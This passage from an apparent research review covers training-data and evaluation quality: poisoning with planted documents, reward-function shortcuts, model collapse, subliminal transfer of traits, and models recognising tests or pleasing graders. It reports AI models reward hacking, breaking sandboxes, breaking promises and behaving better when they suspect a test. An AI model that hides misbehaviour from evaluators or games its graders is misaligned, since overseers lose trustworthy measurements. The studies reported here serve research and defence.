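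O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise technical knowledge. A model can produce rude replies using words it learned from harmless text, but is unlikely to produce the correct details of a laboratory method that are missing from its training data. This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, though they present it as speculation.

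Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out knowledge has the same drawback. They taught their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

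They think the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. In toxicity detection, the words are usually all familiar, and the model has to distinguish how they are used. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could have trouble teaching such a model to refuse questions about one medical subject and answer questions about another.

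Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for keeping hazardous text and labelling it. They put a special token beside hazardous sentences in a further round of pretraining. They then trained the model to give the hazardous answer when that token was present and to refuse when it was absent, as it would be in normal use. Their models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and kept 93% of their score on a broad test of knowledge. The models also refused more selectively when they had learned more about the hazardous subject.

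Chen and colleagues had already objected to earlier labelling methods because the model still learns the dangerous material, so someone may find a way to extract it. If the weights are open, an attacker could presumably insert the special token. Labelling is therefore better suited to models that developers keep on their own servers, where they can control what reaches the model.

### A few bad documents in a large collection

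Someone may also plant text in the training data, for instance to make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Suppose 250 planted documents are enough, however much other text the model is trained on. In a collection of 400 million documents, that is one in 1.6 million. If every sound document has a quality score of 1 and every planted one scores 0, the average falls only to 0.9999994.

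If the collection were ten times as large but had the same 250 planted documents, its average score would be even better because bad documents would make up a smaller share of it. It would be no safer, since the danger in this example depends on the number of bad documents. In practice, the planted documents might also be well written and score 1.

Sampling has the same weakness. A reviewer would have to read about 4.8 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted ones, and would also have to recognise it as planted.

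A filter helps only if it leaves too few planted documents to do damage:

planted documents left = number planted × (1 − share the filter catches)

A filter that catches 90% of planted documents is enough if the attacker plants 1,000, because the 100 that remain are too few for the attack to work. If the attacker plants 2,500, the 250 that remain are enough. A developer therefore needs a limit on how many documents an attacker could have planted. Records of where each document came from can provide one. If the developer accepts at most 50 documents from any one website, an attacker who controls four sites can plant at most 200.

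### Filtering demonstrations

Developers also train models on demonstrations, which are recordings of a task for the model to imitate. Robot demonstrations are useful for studying filters because researchers can deliberately damage some of them, hide the labels that show which are damaged, and see which ones a filter removes.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven quality metrics on demonstrations of a simulated robot arm carrying an object to a goal. In one experiment, the arm dropped the object on the way in 40% of the demonstrations. Bedi measured how well each metric detected this defect using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect detection, 0.5 means the metric does no better than chance, and below 0.5 means it tends to score defective demonstrations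 higher than clean ones.

Smoothness of movement had an AUROC of 0.24, meaning that it scored the defective demonstration above the clean one about three times out of four. An arm can move smoothly while dropping an object. In another experiment, where the main defects were shaky movements and missing endings, a metric that rewarded variety of movement had an AUROC of 0.00. It ranked every defective demonstration above every clean one because it counted shaking as variety.

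Even good detection restored only part of the lost performance. The success rate at carrying the object was 62.7% after training on clean demonstrations and 36.0% after training on the mixture. Using the best metric for the dropped-object defect (AUROC 0.86) raised the rate to 48.0%, recovering 12 of the 27 lost points. Using another metric (AUROC 0.76) recovered only about one point.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) covers a harder case, with 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the robot arm dropped a bowl. For each metric, Bedi kept the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations and trained a robot controller on them.

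| Training data | Detection (AUROC) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 clean demonstrations | – | 93.3% |
| 60 chosen by smoothness and time of release combined | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| 60 chosen by similarity to clean demonstrations | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| 60 chosen for low variety of movement | 0.28 | 77.8% |
| 60 chosen by time of release alone | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| All 80 | – | 3.3% |

Filtering with the best detector produced one of the worst controllers, even though the detector checked for the right fault, an early release of the bowl. Bedi attributes this to the detector keeping many demonstrations in which the arm dropped the bowl slightly later than usual and discarding some clean ones.

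The fixed cut-off probably matters as much as the choice of metric. With 64 defective demonstrations and only 20 discarded, even perfect detection would leave 44 defective ones among the 60 that were kept. The success rate depends on which defective ones remain, and for some metrics it varied greatly between training runs. The similarity metric also needs demonstrations already known to be clean, and a developer who had those could train on them instead.

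Bedi also found that several metrics had seemed perfect only because defective recordings were longer than successful ones. Defective recordings ran for 500 steps because the arm never finished the task, while successful ones ended after about 325. Once Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, these metrics did much worse, and one fell from an AUROC of 1.00 to 0.44. Failed agent attempts may also differ in length from successful ones, so a transcript scanner could learn the same shortcut.

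In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) tested filters that score each phase of the movement separately, which might work better because a drop happens at one moment. The method chose a metric for each phase and averaged the results, but it was never the best on any of the three tasks. Three of the four phases contained no defect, so averaging reduced the weight of the only informative phase to about a quarter. As with a single quality score, the normal phases compensated for the one in which the arm dropped the object.

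### Defective reward functions

Filtering text or demonstrations determines which examples a model sees. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and a reward function determines which ones training reinforces. If a defect in the reward function lets an attempt pass without completing the task, training can make that behavior common, even if it was rare and accidental at first.

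A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and that the other 99% do the work honestly and pass 20% of the time. The developer trains the model on the attempts that passed, so that its next attempts resemble them, and repeats the process. If x is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, then:

share in the next round = x / (x + 0.2(1 − x))

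| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | All passes | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 5 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would see rapid progress, even though the share of tasks the model actually completes falls from 20% to 3%. The example assumes the model does not get better at honest work. If it did, the shortcut would spread more slowly but would still have an advantage as long as it passed more often than honest work.

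The shortcut spreads faster when tasks are harder, so difficult tasks need the most carefully designed reward functions. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time instead of 20%, the shortcut's share would rise from 1% to only about 2.4% by the fifth round.

Looking for shortcuts among the passes also helps. In the first round, only 1% of all attempts use the shortcut, but about 5% of the passes do. Someone who can recognise it would therefore need to read only about a fifth as many transcripts to find a case as they would if they searched all attempts. The best time to look is before the second round, while the developer can still repair the reward function and discard the affected attempts without retraining the model.

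## Can a model's own output be safely used as training data?

Developers often train models on text other models have written, because human-written data can be scarce or expensive, especially for long tasks, and models can produce examples far faster than people. Developers also use generated data for distillation, which passes abilities from one model (the teacher) to another (the student), often a smaller and cheaper one.

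### Checking generated data

Model output is easiest to check when a program can verify the answer, by running tests on code or comparing a number with the correct one. A developer can then use rejection sampling, in which the teacher model attempts each task several times and only the attempts that pass are kept. When there is no single right answer, another model can grade the output, and people can read a sample of what passes.

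Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, combined all of these. They trained agents that search the web and write up the results, using about 8,000 tasks written by models. Tasks with checkable facts went through four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web and turned what it found into a question and a list of criteria for a good answer.
2. GPT-5 wrote a program to score answers against the criteria.
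3. Automated checks removed tasks with inconsistent criteria or faulty programs, which left 5,934 of the original 17,000.
4. Tongyi DeepResearch, an existing research agent, attempted each task five times. After a failure, it got feedback and three more tries. The researchers kept only attempts that earned full marks.

Rejection sampling works less well on hard tasks. With p, a and b from the measurement model (the true success rate and the rates of false passes and false failures):

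share of kept attempts that are wrong = (1 − p)a / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a check passes 10% of the teacher model's wrong attempts and all of its correct ones. About 2% of the kept attempts are wrong if the teacher succeeds 80% of the time, and 29% are wrong if it succeeds 20% of the time. Repeated attempts make this worse. For a task the teacher cannot do at all, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one false pass.

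Xie and colleagues compared 110 of their programs' judgments with people's. The judgments matched in 108 cases, and in the other two a program had accepted a wrong answer. The estimate of a, the share of wrong answers that the programs accept, depends on how many of the 110 answers were wrong. It would be 10% if 20 were wrong and 2.5% if 80 were.

Grading long reports was harder. When a model judged whether each report met each criterion, about half of the reports got nearly full marks. When it judged whether each report beat a reference report, almost all lost. Neither method separated good reports from bad ones, so the researchers had the model score both reports from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The results still depended on the judge. A second model ranked three reports in the same order as the first model on only 28 of 45 tasks.

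### What an audit of 100 items can show

People then audited 100 of the tasks with checkable facts and 100 of the report-writing tasks, all chosen at random from the final data.

| What the auditors checked | Checkable tasks that passed | Report tasks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 99% | 96% |
| Question or task | 99% | 98% |
| Scoring program | 97% | – |
| Final answer or report | 100% | 98% |

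An earlier check of 50 scoring programs had found two that did not run properly and six that applied the criteria incorrectly. The researchers credit rejection sampling for the improvement. This is plausible for programs that are too strict, because they tend to reject every attempt, which removes the task, but rejection sampling would not remove programs that are too lenient.

The final data contain 5,070 tasks with checkable facts. If 3% of the answers were wrong, an audit of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no wrong answers, so finding none in the audit is compatible with roughly 150 wrong answers in the final data. The three faulty scoring programs are compatible with an error rate between 0.6% and 8.5%, or about 30 to 430 faulty programs.

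That is good evidence of high average quality, but only weak evidence that rare, deliberate defects are absent. If someone had planted ten harmful tasks, the auditors would have had an 82% chance of selecting none of them. Some defects are also properties of the whole dataset, so reading one item at a time may never reveal them.

### Model collapse

If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, performance can deteriorate with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rare parts of the original data disappear, leaving less variety.

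Suppose one in 1,000 human answers uses an unusual method, and each new model learns from 1,000 of its predecessor's answers. Even if the predecessor is exactly as likely as humans to use each method, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of its 1,000 answers uses the unusual one. The next model then has no examples of that method to learn from or pass on. All 1,000 answers may still be correct, so checking them individually would not reveal the loss.

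Random errors also accumulate. Suppose each "model" is an estimate of an average. The first is estimated from a batch of human measurements, and its expected squared error is 1 unit. It generates a new batch of the same size, and the second model estimates the average from that batch. This adds another unit of expected squared error, so the second model's total is 2 units. After G generations, the total is G units. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a general version of the doubling from the first model to the second.

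*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers need not throw away the old data. In the example, suppose generation G uses the human batch and every generated batch so far. The newest batch is then only 1/G of the data, so it adds only 1/G² to the squared error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

| Generation | Error using only the latest batch | Error keeping every batch | Error if all those batches were human | Human share when keeping every batch |
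|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 1% |

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the tenth generation has collapsed even when every batch is kept, because its error is more than 15 times that of a model trained on ten human batches. But its error is only about 55% higher than the first generation's and will barely grow after that.

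The two results also rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic one assumes that each generation of models learns only from model output, while the optimistic one assumes that developers keep all the original data and train on a growing collection. Seddik and colleagues studied a middle case, in which developers mix human and generated data, and estimated the largest amount of generated data that still avoids collapse.

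In practice, developers add new human data and reject bad output, which should help, but web text increasingly includes model output that nobody has labelled. Rejecting output can also make the data less varied. For example, QUEST's demonstrations leave out the tasks that Tongyi DeepResearch never solved, although 864 of them were used later, in reinforcement learning.

### Subliminal learning

Generated data can also pass on a trait that no reader can find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. A typical experiment goes as follows:

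1. Researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

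The student often names owls much more than it did before. The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, and one student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference, so researchers also train control students on output from a teacher without the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used such controls for eight kinds of task, including lists of names, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. Animal preferences passed to students in all eight, but not every time. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not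 transfer.

The preference may transfer because the teacher and student share a base model. The changes that make the teacher prefer owls may also slightly alter which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting parameters can imitate those numbers by making similar changes, which also give it the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on any of the teacher's output moves such a student towards the teacher. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem does not show how strong the effect will be.

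### Is the effect robust?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect came from LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter added to a model instead of changing all the model's parameters. The adapter's rank determines how much it can change. They found transfer only at intermediate ranks, and none when they trained all the parameters.

Feng and colleagues traced the first result to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every rank. With a suitable rate for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. A student with all its parameters trained on the 25,800 sequences answered "cat" only 3% of the time, but the trait transferred strongly with 500,000 sequences. Feng and colleagues reported results from the learning rate that gave the most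 transfer in each case, so the 87% figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen models, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model, which originally named wolves 9% of the time, did so 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt from its training and 13% with an empty one.

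According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that preferences for animals and trees are simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones:

| Teacher's trait | What it generated | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
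| Replies in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French in 23.5% of replies to such prompts | 0% with male names |
| Hacks a chess game to win | 100,000 number sequences | Tried to hack in 58.3% of games | 10.9% without training |

Control students, trained on numbers generated by teachers without the hacking trait, hacked in at most 7.3% of games. The letter-counting student learned from ordinary text. In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone, so developers who share only text may see weaker transfer.

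A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model without writing any of the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own replies to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher only scored each token by how likely the teacher was to produce it. The students became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teacher's own replies.

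Readers can sometimes detect the teacher's preference in the data. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every apparent reference to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify. A more careful content check might catch such data, but a list of numbers contains much less evidence to check.

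### Using a different base model

The most obvious precaution is to use a teacher and student with different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer when researchers swapped number data between OLMo and Qwen models. For example, Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

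Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more widely and did find transfer. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student. The last column gives the median gain among those students only.

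| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer from teacher to student is much stronger when the two models share a starting point, but it can happen without one. The effect is then usually small, though one student with different starting parameters and data order gained 61 points. Some of the strongest results across Pythia models came from unusually long training that also damaged the students' language ability. When the teacher scored the student's own text, however, a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

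For QUEST, Xie and colleagues trained their main model from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using demonstrations from Tongyi DeepResearch, which is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also trained a version from Qwen3-30B-A3B, so that student shared its teacher's base model. Nothing suggests that Tongyi DeepResearch has a harmful trait, but if it did, the second student would probably be more likely to pick it up, even from the same demonstrations.

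### Recording where generated data came from

A quality check that covers only content could approve harmless-looking numbers from a model that hacks its tests. The check also needs a record of which models produced the data and how.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The teacher's exact version and base model | Transfer is strongest when the student has the same base model |
| The teacher's instructions | A system prompt can give a teacher a trait |
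| Every model that scored or selected data | A model can pass on a trait without writing any text |
| How developers trained the teacher | Its visible behaviour may not show how much it will pass on |
| What tests of the teacher had found, and when | Later tests may reveal a trait that nobody knew about |
| How developers will train the student | The same data produced a 3% rate with one method and 87% with another |
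| Which items people wrote | Developers need to keep human data to limit model collapse |

A dataset's record should include how the data was selected, even when people wrote all the text. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a preference by choosing pairs of answers from an existing dataset. The record should also include how the teacher model was trained, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents.

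The date of each test matters because data can look safe until someone learns more about the teacher. A developer might approve a batch in March, then discover in June that the teacher cheats on coding tasks. With these records, a rule like an ATLAS virtual defect could flag every batch the teacher wrote, scored or selected. It could also flag batches from the teacher's students, since those students may have acquired the same habit. Xie and colleagues name the models they used at each stage of QUEST, at least seven in total, so others could trace them in this way.

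### Training a trial student

A developer can also train a trial model on the data before using them to train the real one. For comparison, the developer needs to train a control model on answers to the same prompts from a model without the suspected trait. If only the trial model picks up the trait, the data are probably responsible.

A small trial model saves money but may give false reassurance, because its base model differs from the real student's. A low-rank adapter on the real base model is probably a better choice. It still costs much less than training all the parameters, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments it revealed simple traits most strongly. They suspect that complex traits need higher ranks, so trying several ranks would be sensible.

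The choice of test questions also matters. A student might show a trait only with its training system prompt, or only when a trigger such as a female name appears. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. A student can also pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, as some did in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

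Egan and colleagues developed a method that, unlike these tests, does not require some idea of what to look for. They had one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks, trained a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, and compared how the parameters changed. A trait should push every copy in the same direction by a similar amount, while a skill should matter more for some tasks than others. The method favours consistent changes by dividing the average change in each direction by its variance.

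Suppose a trait changes four copies by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a skill changes them by 8, 2, 6 and 0. The skill has a larger average change (4 compared with 1), but also a larger variance (10 compared with 0.005). Dividing the average by the variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the trait stands out. The full method also accounts for changes that tend to occur together.

To find out what the consistent change does, the researchers exaggerated it and asked the model unrelated questions. The model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in its answers. Removing the change suppressed the preference with little effect on the model's performance at its task.

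Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, using the same instruction to create the trait for every task. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. It might also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes another technique, which examines the parameters of a single trained student and identified the trait in nearly every student tested.

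## What if the system being assessed shapes its own test results?

A model that writes training data can pass on traits that nobody notices in the text. Models also help produce evaluation data, sometimes for tests of themselves. A model can have four roles in its own assessment, and each undermines a different assumption of ordinary quality control.

| Role | What the model does | Assumption that can fail |
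|---|---|---|
| Subject | Takes the test | It behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested |
| Author | Writes tasks or reference answers | The choice of tasks does not depend on the model's own gaps |
| Grader | Marks attempts | Mistakes in grading do not depend on whose work it is, and a second grader will catch them |
| Engineer | Writes or repairs the test software | The measuring instrument is independent of the thing it measures |

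One assessment can involve several of these roles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a behavioural audit in which AI investigators carried out about 4,100 investigations per model. As an experiment, Anthropic then had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review the assessment.

### When the subject recognises the test

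Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early case from September 2025. In about 13% of Anthropic's automated tests, Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was being tested or refused to answer. Anthropic found that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

Let t be the share of test attempts in which a model recognises the test. Let d be its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise the test, and g the rate when it does. Then:

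observed rate = (1 − t)d + tg

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 13% of tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 8.8%, which is close to the true rate of 10%. If it recognises 80% of them, the observed rate is 2.8%.

There may be nothing wrong with any single transcript in this example. The tools worked, the record is complete, and a human expert who reread it would agree with the grade. In the measurement model, a and b are both zero, and the observed rate correctly describes how the system behaves in the test. But the evaluator wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use, which the test does not measure. Format checks, a second grader and a larger sample would not change the error.

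Test recognition is therefore a defect in the data. A veto rule that excludes every transcript in which the model says it suspects a test may only partly correct this. Suppose the same model recognises half of the tests but says so in only 13% of all attempts. The observed rate is 5.5%. Excluding the 13% raises it to 6.2%, still far below 10%, because most of the affected transcripts remain. The rule could also remove the most extreme scenarios, if those look most like tests.

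Mythos 5.1 voiced suspicion about as often as earlier models, but Anthropic also found signs of unvoiced awareness when it examined the model's internal activity. A defect record should therefore distinguish recognition that the model voiced, recognition that internal analysis suggested, and attempts that nobody has checked. Treating silence as proof that the model suspected nothing would be the kind of mistake that ATLAS avoided with its UNCHECKED markers.

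The problem has grown since. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company expects this to get harder with future models, according to the Macedonian news report *Anthropic шокираше* from Denar.mk.

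### Does recognition change the conclusions?

Test recognition may not change the overall assessment much. Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced suspicion much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic also suspects that recognition affects behaviour for a fairly innocent reason, by reminding the model of its ethical principles.

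Anthropic points out that a measurement can still be invalid when the cause is innocent. The company could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests were partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Suppressing internal activity is also imprecise and could change behaviour in other ways, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how the model would act if it did not suspect a test.

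The formula can sometimes limit how much of a difference between models recognition could explain. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, where most tasks were impossible to solve without getting out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1%. That is possible, especially since a weak sandbox may look like a test, but it is a lot to assume in order to explain the whole improvement. Recognition could more easily explain a small difference, such as the one between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%.

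### Pleasing the grader

A model can also do well on a test because it has learned what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader wants. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically, so good scores cannot distinguish them, however many such tests the evaluator runs.

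The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set of documents reversed these preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

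The researchers conveyed the preference through training because stating it in the prompt can itself look like a test. When they did state it in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both come from a training run meant to improve the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

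| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who tested only the late copy in the right-hand column would see a model that keeps its promise 91% of the time, and the transcripts would be genuine and correctly graded. But a copy of the same model with the opposite beliefs about the grader and the leadership breaks its promise almost every time, as did the late version before any of this fine-tuning. The honest transcripts are therefore poor evidence that the model is honest, though they are good evidence of what it does when it expects a reward for honesty.

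The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. On average, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

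The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target for each model. But on three of the four tests, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because that training had been less effective. The method also picked out models trained to exploit flawed graders, though the size of the effect varied. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in a version trained to exploit graders. In Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

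These results show that more realistic tests would solve only part of the problem. A reward-seeking model may treat a monitor in ordinary use as another grader and keep behaving well, then behave differently where it thinks nobody is checking. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves.

### Models that write test items

When a model writes a test, the test can leave out whatever the model refuses to write. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues encountered such refusals while preparing a study of AI judges, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). They began with 50 requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance, and 39 requests involving violence or other obvious harms. GPT-4o mini wrote five variations of each request in the advice group. It refused to vary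 several of the violent requests, so the researchers wrote those variations themselves.

They ended up with 300 requests in the advice group and 56 in the violence group. The violence group's share of the total had fallen from 44% to 16%. This did not distort their results because they reported the groups separately, but it could distort a single average across both groups. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of the violence requests and 2% of the advice requests. Its overall unsafe rate would be 9.9% with the original mix and 4.8% with the final one.

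A model may also write a wrong reference answer and then give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. As with TheoPhysEval, rechecking only the failures would miss this error. Asking the same model to review the item may not help either, because it is likely to repeat the mistake.

AI investigators, like those in Anthropic's audit, have a similar limitation. If they steer a conversation, the results will not show kinds of misbehaviour they never try to provoke. Anthropic lists several possible gaps in its audit, including limited coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents.

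### Favouritism and disagreement among graders

A model that grades its own work might score it too leniently. To test for this, Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. It told the grader either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

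Such a small shift can change a pass/fail verdict only if the score is within 0.1 points of the cut-off. It matters more in a close comparison between companies, because it always favours the same one. The experiment measures only the effect of naming the author. Hiding the name would remove that effect, but a grader might still give higher scores to reasoning that resembles its own.

Evaluators can use judges from several companies to reduce favouritism, but those judges may apply different standards of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six models judge the same answers on six criteria, including safety. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but also works with more than two raters. The table gives the results for the safety criterion in English.

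| Type of request | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence and other obvious harms | 92% | 0.60 |

For advice, the judges agreed on 74% of paired verdicts, which is no more than expected by chance. Most judges called nearly every answer safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. If five of six judges always agree and the sixth always dissents, 10 of the 15 possible pairs agree. Raw agreement is then 67%, but this doesn't show that the judges can tell better answers from worse ones.

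A majority vote would overrule Haiku every time, and the study had no human labels to show whether that would be right. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, had also written all the answers, and it gave every original advice answer and its translations the same safety verdict. Three judges from other companies were almost as uniform, so this may not be self-preference.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges on answers to harmful requests in Chinese. Several models produced the reference labels, and three human experts checked samples of them. On requests altered to hide their harmful content, no judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. Two kinds of alteration lowered the detection rate of all seven judges. Judges can therefore share a weakness even when they disagree about many answers.

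### When two checks miss the same defect

A second check is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Let m be the share of defects that each of two checks misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a defect is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² is the chance that both would miss it if their errors were independent, and the rest is the effect of the correlation. If each check misses 20% of defects, the results are:

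| Correlation (r) | Defects that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses three times as many defects as two independent checks would. A much worse second check, one that missed 40% of defects, could be more useful if its errors were independent of the first check's. The pair would then miss only 8%.

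Correlated checks can also lead an evaluator to underestimate how many defects remain. Suppose a test contains 100 defects and two checks find 80 each, with 72 found by both. The second check found 90% of the defects that the first one found, so an evaluator who assumes the checks are independent would estimate that it found 90% of all defects. Since it found 80, the estimated total would be about 89. The two checks found 88 between them, so the evaluator would conclude that about one defect remains, when there are actually 12.

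None of this requires a model to have bad intentions. Two models that learned from similar text may misread the same technical convention, as might two human colleagues with the same training. Models from one family probably share more of these errors, which limits how much Mythos 5's review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment can reassure Anthropic. But Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal discussions, so it might notice something the assessment had left out.

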